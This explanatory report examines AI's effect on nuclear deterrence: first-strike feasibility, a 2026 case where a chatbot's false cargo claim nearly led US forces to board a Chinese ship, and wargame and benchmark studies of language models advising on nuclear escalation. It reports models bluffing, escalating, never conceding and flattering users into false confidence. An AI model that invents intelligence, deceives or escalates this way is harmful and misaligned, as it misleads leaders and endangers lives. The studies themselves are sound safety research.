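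An attacker would need fewer interceptors after a successful first strike, because fewer missiles would be left to stop. If five missiles survived at Hami, about 1,200 interceptors would be enough to have one within reach of each. But a single surviving submarine that fired 16 similar missiles almost at once could require about 6,300, because the satellites would have to cover every latitude from which it might fire.

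### Could a large AI lead make a first strike feasible?

Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept any country from being able to disarm a major nuclear rival. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then build surveillance satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than its rival could respond. In his longer essay, he envisages about 100,000 space-based interceptors and estimates that the leading country would need two to five years to gain a first-strike capability once its AI lead was large enough. He thinks only the United States and China could plausibly attempt this.

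Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive, though they take seriously the possibility that very fast AI progress could change this. Their interview came before Pimpale's article and neither responds to the other, but they differ on several premises.

One question is how fast AI could make hardware cheaper. Pimpale draws on the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spent 28 to 48 per cent of their total on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. AI could do much of this work. But even if it did all of it for nothing, production costs would remain at 31 to 51 per cent of the original total, a two- to threefold reduction. A tenfold reduction would also require production to become three to five times cheaper.

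Pimpale expects components to become cheaper. For example, a device satellites use to work out their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand, and most of the difference is research and testing. But somebody would still have to run the tests, build the satellites and launch them. He acknowledges in the longer essay that experiments would eventually limit how much AI could speed up development. The AISI result suggests that AI's software skills may arrive well before the mid-2030s, but it is much weaker evidence about factories.

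Winter-Levy expects hardware projects on this scale to take years and be visible, giving rivals time to react. He is more concerned about AI that analyses intelligence the United States already collects. A sudden improvement in this analysis could go unnoticed by a rival and create a temporary "window" in which the rival's weapons were easier to find. This is the more plausible route to a quick breakthrough, but it would not provide the interceptors that Pimpale's plan relies on to stop surviving missiles.

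They also disagree about countermeasures. Pimpale's argument depends on the cost of countering each weapon an adversary adds. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000, building more missiles would no longer be a cheap way to overcome the defence.

This comparison leaves out the interceptors in orbit that would be too far away to reach the missiles. Under the main assumptions used for Hami, each extra missile there would require about 250 more interceptors, which would cost about $25 million at $100,000 each. The leader might still be able to keep up with real ICBMs, since each one and its silo cost far more than $1 million, but it would have much more trouble with cheap unarmed missiles that looked real during launch. Of Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors, about 400 would be within reach of Hami if the missiles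 there burned for 190 seconds, but only about 85 if they burned for 100.

Winter-Levy stresses that many countermeasures, such as building decoys or driving launchers faster, need no advanced technology. Pimpale replies to this kind of objection that the state leading in AI would counter each measure faster than its rival could develop new ones. But he also writes that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than defending against retaliation.

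The Cold War submarine record gives some support to both sides. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, and the United States held an advantage for years. But according to Winter-Levy, the advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike, and the Soviet Union eventually reduced it with longer-range missiles and safer patrol areas.

A weaker state could also try to slow its rival's AI development by disrupting chip supplies or sabotaging training, but Pimpale warns that this would work only before the rival's lead became too large. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes a related proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called "mutually-assured AI malfunction". Under this strategy, great powers would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects. A treaty might be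 safer, but Pimpale sees little reason for the leading country to sign one.

The deepest disagreement is about how certain an attacker would need to be. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that it would need to be close to 100 per cent certain of destroying or stopping everything, without ever having tested the whole plan. Small chances of failure at each step would add up, as in an attack on mobile launchers. Pimpale would object that missile defence can compensate for one failure. That is true, but a serious failure against submarines could leave the defence with far more missiles than it could handle.

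Pimpale also thinks some leaders might tolerate the loss of a city or two, especially if their country was already at war. He expects more accurate missiles to allow smaller warheads. These could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and make a first strike easier to contemplate.

Winter-Levy explains that nuclear specialists have long disagreed about the value of destroying most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still be devastating. The US government has long favoured trying to limit the damage, because it sees losing two cities as very different from losing 20. Better AI could not settle this disagreement, since it depends on what losses a leader considers acceptable.

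Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon, or would risk a nuclear war on its accuracy. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. Pimpale's longer essay, however, describes a strategy that might not require an attack. The leading country could build its new forces openly and demand that its rival give in. The rival would then have to judge whether those forces could disarm it, with no safe way to find out.

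## AI analysis and advice for leaders in a crisis

A leader judging whether an enemy is about to attack relies on intelligence reports, estimates of the enemy's intentions and a list of possible responses, all prepared by other people. Militaries are starting to use AI for this work. The AI can affect a nuclear decision even if a human still gives the launch order.

### From raw reports to a list of options

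Suppose Chinese missile units leave their bases during a standoff over Taiwan, and American intelligence receives 5,000 reports about it overnight. A program selects the 50 that look most important. If it leaves out a report that these units hold an exercise at the same time every year, nobody will see the innocent explanation or have the chance to judge it.

A language model then summarises the 50 reports. One analyst has put a 70 per cent chance on Beijing having ordered the move because of the standoff, and another has put a 70 per cent chance on the launchers carrying nuclear warheads. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. "China has probably sent out nuclear missiles in response to the crisis" is therefore slightly more likely to be false than true, even though it sounds like a fair summary.

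An AI system might then give a precise-looking estimate, such as an 80 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within two days. Nobody can test such estimates the way weather forecasters test theirs, by checking over hundreds of days whether it rains four times out of five after a forecast of 80 per cent.

Finally, the software suggests responses. If it suggests a nuclear alert, a strike on the launchers and a public warning, but not a phone call to Beijing, the president may still make the call, but only if someone thinks of it under pressure.

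The United States and China both want AI for military decisions. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (July 2026) lists companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose technology the Pentagon plans to run on its classified networks. It quotes the department's aim to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". *China’s Military AI Wish List*, a study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, examined thousands of requests that the Chinese military sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. The requests included AI decision support systems and reflected a desire to speed up military decisions. These are general military programmes, but nuclear commanders draw on much of the same intelligence.

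### The Chinese ship

An incident during the 2026 war with Iran shows how a chatbot's mistake can set military forces in motion. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it on 18 September in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, a report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

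According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo list and asked an AI chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this answer in the usual format for an intelligence report and sent it out.

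The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of those two, along with another source, said military planes were already in the air (quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*, 2026). Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that the analyst had used AI to produce it, found the mistake about the cargo, and called the operation off.

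One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The remark about war is one person's judgement, and boarding a merchant ship is still several steps from war. But The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* is surely right that a boarding would have caused a serious diplomatic incident. The incident would have involved two nuclear-armed states and happened in the middle of a war.

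CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN's story did not give a destination either. The public does not know which chatbot the analyst used or exactly what the analyst asked it. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that it is unclear how officials discovered the error. The Maritime Executive describes the false cargo as a hallucination, the usual term for a language model's invented facts. That is plausible, but the chatbot could also have misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest or drawn a bad inference from accurate intelligence, and each of these errors would need a different remedy.

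Whether the system worked depends on why the officials took a second look. If they always trace such a serious claim back to its sources, it worked, though late, but if somebody just happened to be suspicious, they caught the error by luck. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them, which makes luck more likely.

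The standard format probably helped the error spread. An officer who reads in a familiar report that a cargo "includes nuclear components" will assume that an analyst weighed the evidence and would have flagged any serious doubt. The mixture of sources may have made things worse, because readers could easily have taken the public information and the intercepted signals as two pieces of evidence that agreed, when the chatbot had connected them. Early-warning officers avoid a similar mistake by requiring confirmation from two different kinds of sensor.

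IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by inspectors general, who audit US government departments from within. The senators argued that intelligence should contain no AI-generated errors, particularly when it might prompt action "against a nuclear-armed adversary". They also wanted investigators to find out whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed.

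### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

The ship case was a mistake about facts, but researchers have mostly tested what language models choose to do when given the facts of a crisis.

In an early comparison in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national-security experts and a set of language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models agreed considerably on the broad approach but differed on many individual actions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues cautiously summarise the result as showing that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their responses shifted when the scenario changed. The models also made no significant distinction between players described as pacifists and players described as aggressive sociopaths. The crisis included no nuclear options, and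 newer models have long since replaced those tested. The study is still valuable because it compared models with experts, which few later studies do.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

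He based the two countries loosely on the Cold War superpowers. One had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and leaders willing to take risks. The crises included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources under a deadline, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast what its opponent would do. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from total surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more escalatory one to imitate an accident. Only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

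Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Payne found that the "nuclear taboo", the strong norm against using nuclear weapons, did not restrain the models. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflict accelerated when both sides had high credibility. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Under pressure, they at most reduced the level of violence.

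Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. The table shows each model's record against the other two. Payne gives the totals for all three models and separate percentages for Claude and GPT-5.2, and the remaining figures can be calculated from these.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
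| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

These are small numbers. If deadlines made no difference, chance alone would give GPT-5.2 a split this lopsided in this direction about 3 per cent of the time. The games with deadlines also used different crises, so the stakes or the wording may explain part of the change. Still, Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended crises but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. That would be alarming in an adviser, because real nuclear crises can have very short deadlines.

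### The same question, asked five times

Payne ran a small number of detailed games. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI instead asked short questions a huge number of times.

Two experts with doctorates in international relations wrote 151 scenarios based on scholarship and records of past crises. They removed details that would identify a particular crisis. Seventy-six scenarios concern escalation, and 25 each concern arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping another state from acquiring them. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and recommends one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

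The researchers varied which country the adviser served. In some versions, they also added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. This turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Llama 4 Maverick and four Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.

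The share of escalation responses that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini was the most likely to recommend nuclear use (though only 1.9 per cent of the time) and also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all (58 per cent), a combination that an average would not show.

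A 23 per cent rate of choosing nuclear options is hard to interpret on its own. Two of the five options were nuclear, so random choice would have produced a rate of 40 per cent. With eight peaceful options and two nuclear ones, all the rates might have been lower. Jensen and colleagues stress that there is no correct answer to grade against.

The finding about consistency is easier to interpret. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all matched on only 43 per cent of prompts, and at least four matched on 67 per cent. If all prompts were equally stable, 43 per cent unanimity would imply that a model gave its usual answer about 84 per cent of the time, and at least four answers would then match on about 83 per cent of prompts. The actual 67 per cent is well below that, so stability must vary a lot between prompts. On some questions a model gives almost the same advice every time,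 while on others its advice often changes from one answer to the next.

The researchers shuffled the options before each run and left the models' normal randomness on, and both could have contributed to the disagreement. Reducing the randomness would make answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. An officer who asks a chatbot once will see one confidently worded answer, but asking five or fifty times would show whether the model keeps giving the same one.

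### From player to adviser

In Payne's wargames, models played the leaders and chose actions themselves, and every game produced a winner. A real adviser gives a leader information and options, which the leader may ignore. Wargame results are therefore evidence about what a model might recommend, but not about what a government using it would do.

We would need to know how often AI advice differs from what leaders would have decided anyway, and how often they would follow it, to predict its effect on their decisions. Payne's simulation and the benchmark measured neither. Even judging whether AI models are prone to escalate requires a comparison with humans, because experienced officials sometimes escalate too.

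The studies' results seem to depend on both the model and the way researchers test it.

| What changed | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Nuclear-option rates ranged from 8 to 23 per cent | Jensen and colleagues |
| The country it advised | Seven of eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea | Jensen and colleagues |
| Sentences about survival and nuclear strikes | Three of eight models chose nuclear options more often | Jensen and colleagues |
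| Crises with a deadline | GPT-5.2 went from winning no games to winning most of them | Payne |

In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain, but no pair differed significantly on whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons. A model that is cautious about escalation is therefore not necessarily cautious about everything, and a single "aggressiveness" score would mislead a government choosing between models.

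Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models, given the same crisis, recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Differences in the advice models give to different countries are less obviously a flaw, since North Korea is weaker than its enemies and a good adviser might recommend different things to it. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show whether these differences are a flaw.

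The effect of model version is the hardest to isolate, because neither study put successive versions of one model through the same scenarios. Payne saw strong parallels between the models he tested and an earlier generation that had played a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. In that game, Google's model was ruthless and OpenAI's were very cooperative. This suggests that some tendencies carry over between versions. But the earlier OpenAI models' cooperation would have been a poor guide to GPT-5.2's record in games with deadlines, and developers have since replaced the models tested. A government would have to repeat the tests with each new version.

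The design of the scenario may explain the most striking contrast between the studies. In one, nuclear use was a rare recommendation, while in the other the nuclear taboo was no obstacle. GPT-5.2 took part in both. Part of the explanation may be simple arithmetic. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate in the benchmark, the chance of at least one nuclear strike during a game would be:

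*1 − (1 − 0.019)³¹ ≈ 45 per cent*

Decisions in a real game are not independent, because escalation by one side makes escalation by the other more likely. But the calculation shows that an adviser that almost never recommends nuclear use can still be dangerous if leaders consult it repeatedly during a long crisis and follow its advice.

The ship case shows a bigger gap in the wargames, which don't test whether a model gets the facts right. The researchers supply the facts, and the models only decide what to do about them. A model could give calm, sensible advice in every wargame and still wrongly report that a ship is carrying nuclear components. Nothing in the public account suggests that the chatbot recommended boarding the ship. People made that choice, and it might have been reasonable if the report had been true.

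### Would people catch the mistake?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook errors the machine does not flag. Keating calls the ship report an apparent textbook example. It may be, but nobody has said what checks the analyst made, so carelessness, time pressure and misplaced trust are all possible explanations.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question their data or explain how uncertain it was. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see where the data came from.

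Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied trust in AI advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from a human or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. People with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, which levelled off among those who knew the most. If officials behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them more trusting without making them much better at spotting errors.

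More recent studies examined chatbots. In March, Defense One (2026) reported on Wharton business school research which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users gave people false confidence and isolated them within their existing biases. This could be especially harmful in a crisis, when a leader who already suspects an attack might ask a chatbot about the signs of one and receive a persuasive list.

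None of these experiments tested the small group of officers and officials who would advise on nuclear use. They might do better than the public because they are trained to question sources, or worse because they could have only minutes to decide and would know that ignoring a real attack could be disastrous. The experiments are good evidence that people over-trust machines, but poor evidence of how often this would happen in a nuclear command centre.

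Conventional wars provide rougher evidence. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that personnel early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that up to 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. Having a human in the loop each time did little good if that person did not examine the evidence.

Too little trust is also dangerous, as with missile alarms. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026).

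### The case for an AI adviser

Supporters of AI advice can fairly point out that without it, leaders rely on tired staff who have too many reports, little time and a boss they may not want to contradict. The right test is whether people make fewer serious mistakes with the software than without it.

They could make fewer mistakes even if they trusted the software too much. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that human analysts make an error in 5 per cent of their draft reports and AI in 2 per cent. It also assumes that careful reviewers catch half the errors and trusting ones catch a tenth.

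| How staff produce the reports | Number of reports | Drafts with an error | False reports that circulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drafts, careful review | 1,000 | 50 | 25 |
| AI drafts, careful review | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| AI drafts, trusting review | 1,000 | 20 | 18 |
| AI drafts, trusting review, higher output | 5,000 | 100 | 90 |

With the same number of reports, using AI produces fewer false ones, even when reviewers rarely question it. But if AI also makes reports much easier to produce, the total number of false reports could rise. In this example, the advantage disappears once staff produce about 40 per cent more reports. The severity of the errors also matters, because a misspelt name and an imaginary nuclear cargo would each count as one error.

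Software could also check reports instead of writing them. A program that had to trace every important claim to a source document might have flagged that nothing in the ship's manifest supported the nuclear claim. The American military has already moved in this direction with the Maven targeting system. Keating reports that after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, probably because of outdated data, Palantir changed the system to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations.

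The second benefit would be a wider choice of actions. Military planners usually prepare several courses of action for leaders to compare, but a group under stress may settle on the first few that come to mind. A language model could quickly produce twenty, including unpopular ones, and give the best argument for each. It could also describe how an action would look to the other side. Payne found that the models reasoned in detail about their opponents' beliefs and likely reactions. He considers AI simulation a powerful tool for strategic analysis if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning.

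An AI adviser can also be cautious. Gemini recommended no escalation in more than half of its responses. A government could deliberately use a system like this to argue for restraint whenever its human advisers agreed on using force.

The third benefit would be more time to think, since leaders would gain nine minutes if software could collect and compare the evidence in one minute instead of ten. The software could also show them what they did not know, whether more information was coming and what they would lose by waiting for it. This would support the option of a delayed response, which Winnefeld wants presidents to have when a warning may be false. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that US Special Operations Command officials spoke of AI as a way to give troops more time, not to help eliminate targets.

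A Pentagon official quoted in the same article wanted instead to identify targets faster and so speed up strikes. The main weakness of the argument about time is that faster analysis gives people longer to think only if their organisation lets them use the time saved that way. The Chinese military's requests to suppliers show the same interest in speed, and a government that thinks its rival will decide in five minutes may not feel able to take longer.

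Payne's finding that his models never chose accommodation or withdrawal also counts against the argument about options. An AI adviser with this tendency might offer twenty options and still leave out a concession, which may be the one that ends the crisis. In 1962, President Kennedy helped resolve the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. Staff could instruct the software to include concessions, but they would first have to notice that it tended to omit them.

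All of this assumes that the AI adviser has been properly tested, but some of its work is much easier to test than the rest. A government can give a model thousands of old cargo manifests and count how often it identifies the goods correctly, but it cannot score a recommendation to threaten nuclear war in the same way. To test such advice, Jensen and colleagues suggest repeating each question, changing the order of the answers and the countries involved, and checking whether the list of options leaves out answers the model would otherwise give. These checks can reveal unstable advice, but advice that passes them could still be unwise.

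An examiner could build harder tests from past crises, for example by giving a language model the warning data from the American false alarm of 1979 and checking whether it urged the president to wait. But the model was probably trained on many accounts of that night and could recognise it. Jensen and colleagues disguised the historical cases behind their scenarios, and a government could do the same with false alarms, though it would have no real nuclear missile attack to include.

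## Why a believed capability can matter as much as a real one

Geist and Lohn claim that AI's strategic effect "depends as much or more on adversaries' perceptions of its capabilities" as on its real performance. In Pimpale's scenario of a large AI lead, for example, the weaker country has to guess whether its rival's new forces could disarm it.

The three workshops in 2017 that produced the claim had 16, 19 and 15 participants. At the largest, seven people said they worked on AI, five on national security, three on both and four on neither. The last included officials from the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department. Geist and Lohn report what the groups argued but do not count how many people held each view. Since expert opinion is weak evidence, the claim depends on the reasoning behind it, which has three premises and a conclusion:

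1. States act on what they believe about a rival's forces.
2. Outsiders find it hard to observe what an AI system can do.
3. Losing the ability to retaliate would be catastrophic, so states plan for the worst.
4. Therefore, a system that does not work can still change a rival's behaviour.

States act on what they believe. Before anyone fires a weapon, software that finds missile launchers can therefore affect a rival only through what the rival's leaders believe about it.

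Lin also notes that inspectors can count silos but cannot see software at work, which makes it fairly clear that AI is hard to observe. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) makes a similar point about autonomous weapons, because observers cannot directly see how autonomous they are. Even the owner can be misled, as the US Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program showed.

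Leaders tend to plan for the worst, but not always. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, suggests that leaders who fear for their regime's survival may assume the worst about a rival. But he adds that leaders of closed political systems may instead be too confident that they can handle a threat, because their intelligence services give them biased assessments.

The premises support the conclusion that a broken system *can* change behaviour, but they don't establish that perceptions matter "as much or more" than reality. Whether they do depends on the stage of a conflict. During an attack, the system's real performance decides how many weapons survive, whatever anyone believes about it. Before an attack, performance matters to the rival only through the evidence it leaves. Strategic stability is about incentives before an attack, so the "as much or more" claim is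 defensible in that context.

### Whose beliefs, and about what

Four different beliefs are involved, and mistakes about each have different effects. Suppose the United States has software that searches for Chinese launchers.

China's sense of threat depends on what it believes the software can do. Geist and Lohn point out that AI could cause trouble just by casting doubt on whether a state could retaliate at some level of conflict, even if it didn't make nuclear war winnable. The United States might benefit from that doubt without making a threat, because China could back down in a crisis for fear that the software worked. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that contests between nuclear powers depend less on who has more weapons than on who is willing to run a higher risk. Leaders who think they may be disarmed could become too afraid to take that risk, or desperate.

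American beliefs about the same software matter because overconfidence could lead Washington into a crisis it would otherwise avoid. Johnson argues that misplaced faith in AI could remove the uncertainty that makes military planners cautious. Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes classified American wargames in which many participants don't have access to the most secret programmes. The organisers ask them to trust that these capabilities exist and will work. One wargamer called this "magic pixie dust". An official who knows a system only this way has no good basis for judging whether it will work.

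If Chinese engineers are sure that they can hide launchers from the software, their leaders have less reason to fear a first strike. But confidence in fooling software is dangerous when the software's job is to warn of an attack. Geist and Lohn imagine an attacker that thinks it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the other side's AI would classify as safe. It might then attack, expecting that the other side wouldn't retaliate until it was too late.

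Finally, states also have to judge each other's intentions. According to Geist and Lohn, the United States wants to be able to track the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power, but Russia and China fear that the technology could mature into a threat to their own. Even an honest American promise not to use it against them would not remove that fear, because Washington could change its mind and would still have the software. States can also misread the purpose of a weapon meant for retaliation. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably conceived its Poseidon underwater drone as a last-resort means of retaliation, while Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

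Mistaken beliefs can cancel out for a time. Suppose American software rarely finds Chinese launchers, but China's leaders believe it finds nearly all of them unless they have a special cover. The leaders feel safe because they have the cover. If a Chinese test then suggests that the cover doesn't work, they could panic even though the software hasn't improved.

### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows how belief alone could change a decision. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a state's leaders put their loss at 100 if an attack disarms them and at 60 if they fire first. They are in a severe crisis and see a 70 per cent chance that the rival will attack. The expected loss from waiting is:

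*chance of being attacked × chance that the attack would disarm them × 100*

If they think the rival's AI is poor and put the chance that an attack would disarm them at 30 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 0.7 × 0.3 × 100, or 21. That is much less than the 60 from firing first, so they wait. If they think the AI is excellent and put the chance at 90 per cent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 63, and firing first looks slightly better. The two options are equal when they put the chance at about 86 per cent.

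This comparison does not include the AI's true capability. The leaders would fire first as long as they put the chance above 86 per cent, even if the software could not find a single launcher.

Firing first also makes sense only if leaders think an attack is likely. If they put the chance below 60 per cent, waiting is better even if they are certain that an attack would disarm them. In this model, then, no belief about AI would justify a first strike in ordinary peacetime. But a state has less drastic options, such as raising the alert level of its forces or building more warheads. The table is based on the assumption that either step would halve the chance that an attack would disarm the state.

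| Response | Cost | Perceived chance of attack | Response is worthwhile if the perceived chance of being disarmed exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire first in a crisis | 60 | 70% | 86% |
| Raise the alert in a crisis | 5 | 70% | 14% |
| Build warheads in peacetime | 1 | 10% over the coming decade | 20% |
| Fire first in peacetime | 60 | 10% over the coming decade | Never worthwhile |

A state that put the chance at 30 per cent would therefore raise its alert level and build warheads, but not fire first. Mistaken beliefs about AI are much more likely to produce an arms race or a tense crisis than a sudden nuclear attack.

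Less drastic responses, such as an alert, can still lead to a first strike. The rival sees the alert, may fear an attack itself, and might respond with its own alert, which would raise the first state's estimate of the danger. Suppose the first state believes an attack would have an 80 per cent chance of disarming it. If it sees a 70 per cent chance of attack, waiting has an expected loss of 56, so it waits. If the rival's alert raises the chance of attack to 80 per cent, the expected loss rises to 64 and firing first looks better. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players could be trapped in this way, with each one's fear of what the other fears multiplying a small initial chance of attack.

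### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is that it assigns no loss to a state when an attack fails to disarm it. A state whose launchers survived could still lose its cities and millions of people.

Suppose such an attack would cost 50. Waiting would then cost about 46 if the leaders put the chance of being disarmed at 30 per cent, and about 67 if they put it at 90 per cent. The threshold for firing first would fall from 86 to 71 per cent, because waiting is worse than the simple version suggests. But the belief about AI would matter less, because moving from 30 to 90 per cent would add 21 to the cost of waiting, half as much as before. If such an attack were as bad as being disarmed, the belief about AI would make no difference.

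Another omission works in the opposite direction. The model keeps the chance of attack at 70 per cent however good the AI seems, but a rival that could disarm its enemy would have more reason to attack. Suppose the leaders saw a 10 per cent chance of attack when they thought the AI was poor, and 70 per cent when they thought it was excellent. If we include the loss of 50 from a failed attack, the expected loss from waiting would be about 7 in the first case and 67 in the second.

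The model also unrealistically fixes the loss from firing first at 60. A state that attacked the United States would face retaliation from submarines it could not find, which might make its loss closer to 90. At 90, no belief about AI would justify firing first, even with a 70 per cent chance of attack. This is a good reason to think that the model exaggerates the danger of a deliberate first strike against a country with secure forces, but a much weaker reason to rule out alerts and arms-building.

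The model leaves out that the leaders could also make concessions, seek more information or prepare to launch under attack. It also does not cover how they would arrive at a figure such as 70 per cent, and frightened people might not calculate at all.

A companion calculation describes the side with the AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is mainly about the race to build human-level AI, but it includes a formula for a nuclear first strike. In the terms of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a strike becomes worthwhile when the value of success exceeds:

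*(cost of attacking + chance of failure × damage if it fails) ÷ chance of success*

Suppose an attack would do the attacker 10 units of harm, and another 100 if it failed. To justify attacking, the benefit of disarming the enemy would have to exceed about 22 units if the chance of success were 90 per cent, 120 if it were 50 per cent, and 1,000 if it were 10 per cent. A secure second-strike capability deters an attack by making success so unlikely that no benefit could justify it.

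Here, too, leaders can only estimate the chance of success. If a government believed its software gave it a 90 per cent chance when the true figure was 50 per cent, it might attack for a prize worth 30, which could not justify the risk at the true odds. Its overconfidence could start a war even if the enemy had judged the software correctly.

### When belief and reality part

The table sets what the system can do against what the rival believes. For simplicity it treats both as yes or no.

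| | The rival believes it works | The rival believes it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **It works** | The rival hides, arms or gives way, and may find a countermeasure | The rival stays calm, but its weapons are exposed |
| **It doesn't work** | The rival reacts as if it worked, but the owner gains no protection | Little changes, unless the owner believes that it works |

The familiar case in nuclear strategy is a system that works and that the rival believes works. It gives its owner leverage but also gives the rival a reason to counter it, which the rival may do by moving its launchers more often, building decoys or adopting a policy of launch under attack.

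A working system causes no alarm while the rival doesn't believe in it, but that can change suddenly. According to Green and Long, the United States kept its tracking of Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s secret because it feared countermeasures. A spy ring then revealed the tracking to the Soviet Union, and the United States took years to recover some of what it lost. While such a secret holds, the rival may also take risks in a crisis that it would avoid if it knew how vulnerable it was.

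When a system doesn't work but a rival believes it does, both sides can end up worse off. The rival builds weapons it doesn't need and may raise its alert level, leaving the owner with a better-armed, more nervous opponent. If the rival fires, the system won't have destroyed any of the rival's launchers. The owner might still win a concession by bluffing, but it risks provoking an attack it cannot prevent. Geist and Lohn cite missile defence as an earlier technology that fuelled an arms race even though it was not viable.

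A system that doesn't work is mostly a waste of money if nobody believes in it. If only its owner believes it works, it becomes dangerous, because the owner may push a crisis further than the rival expects.

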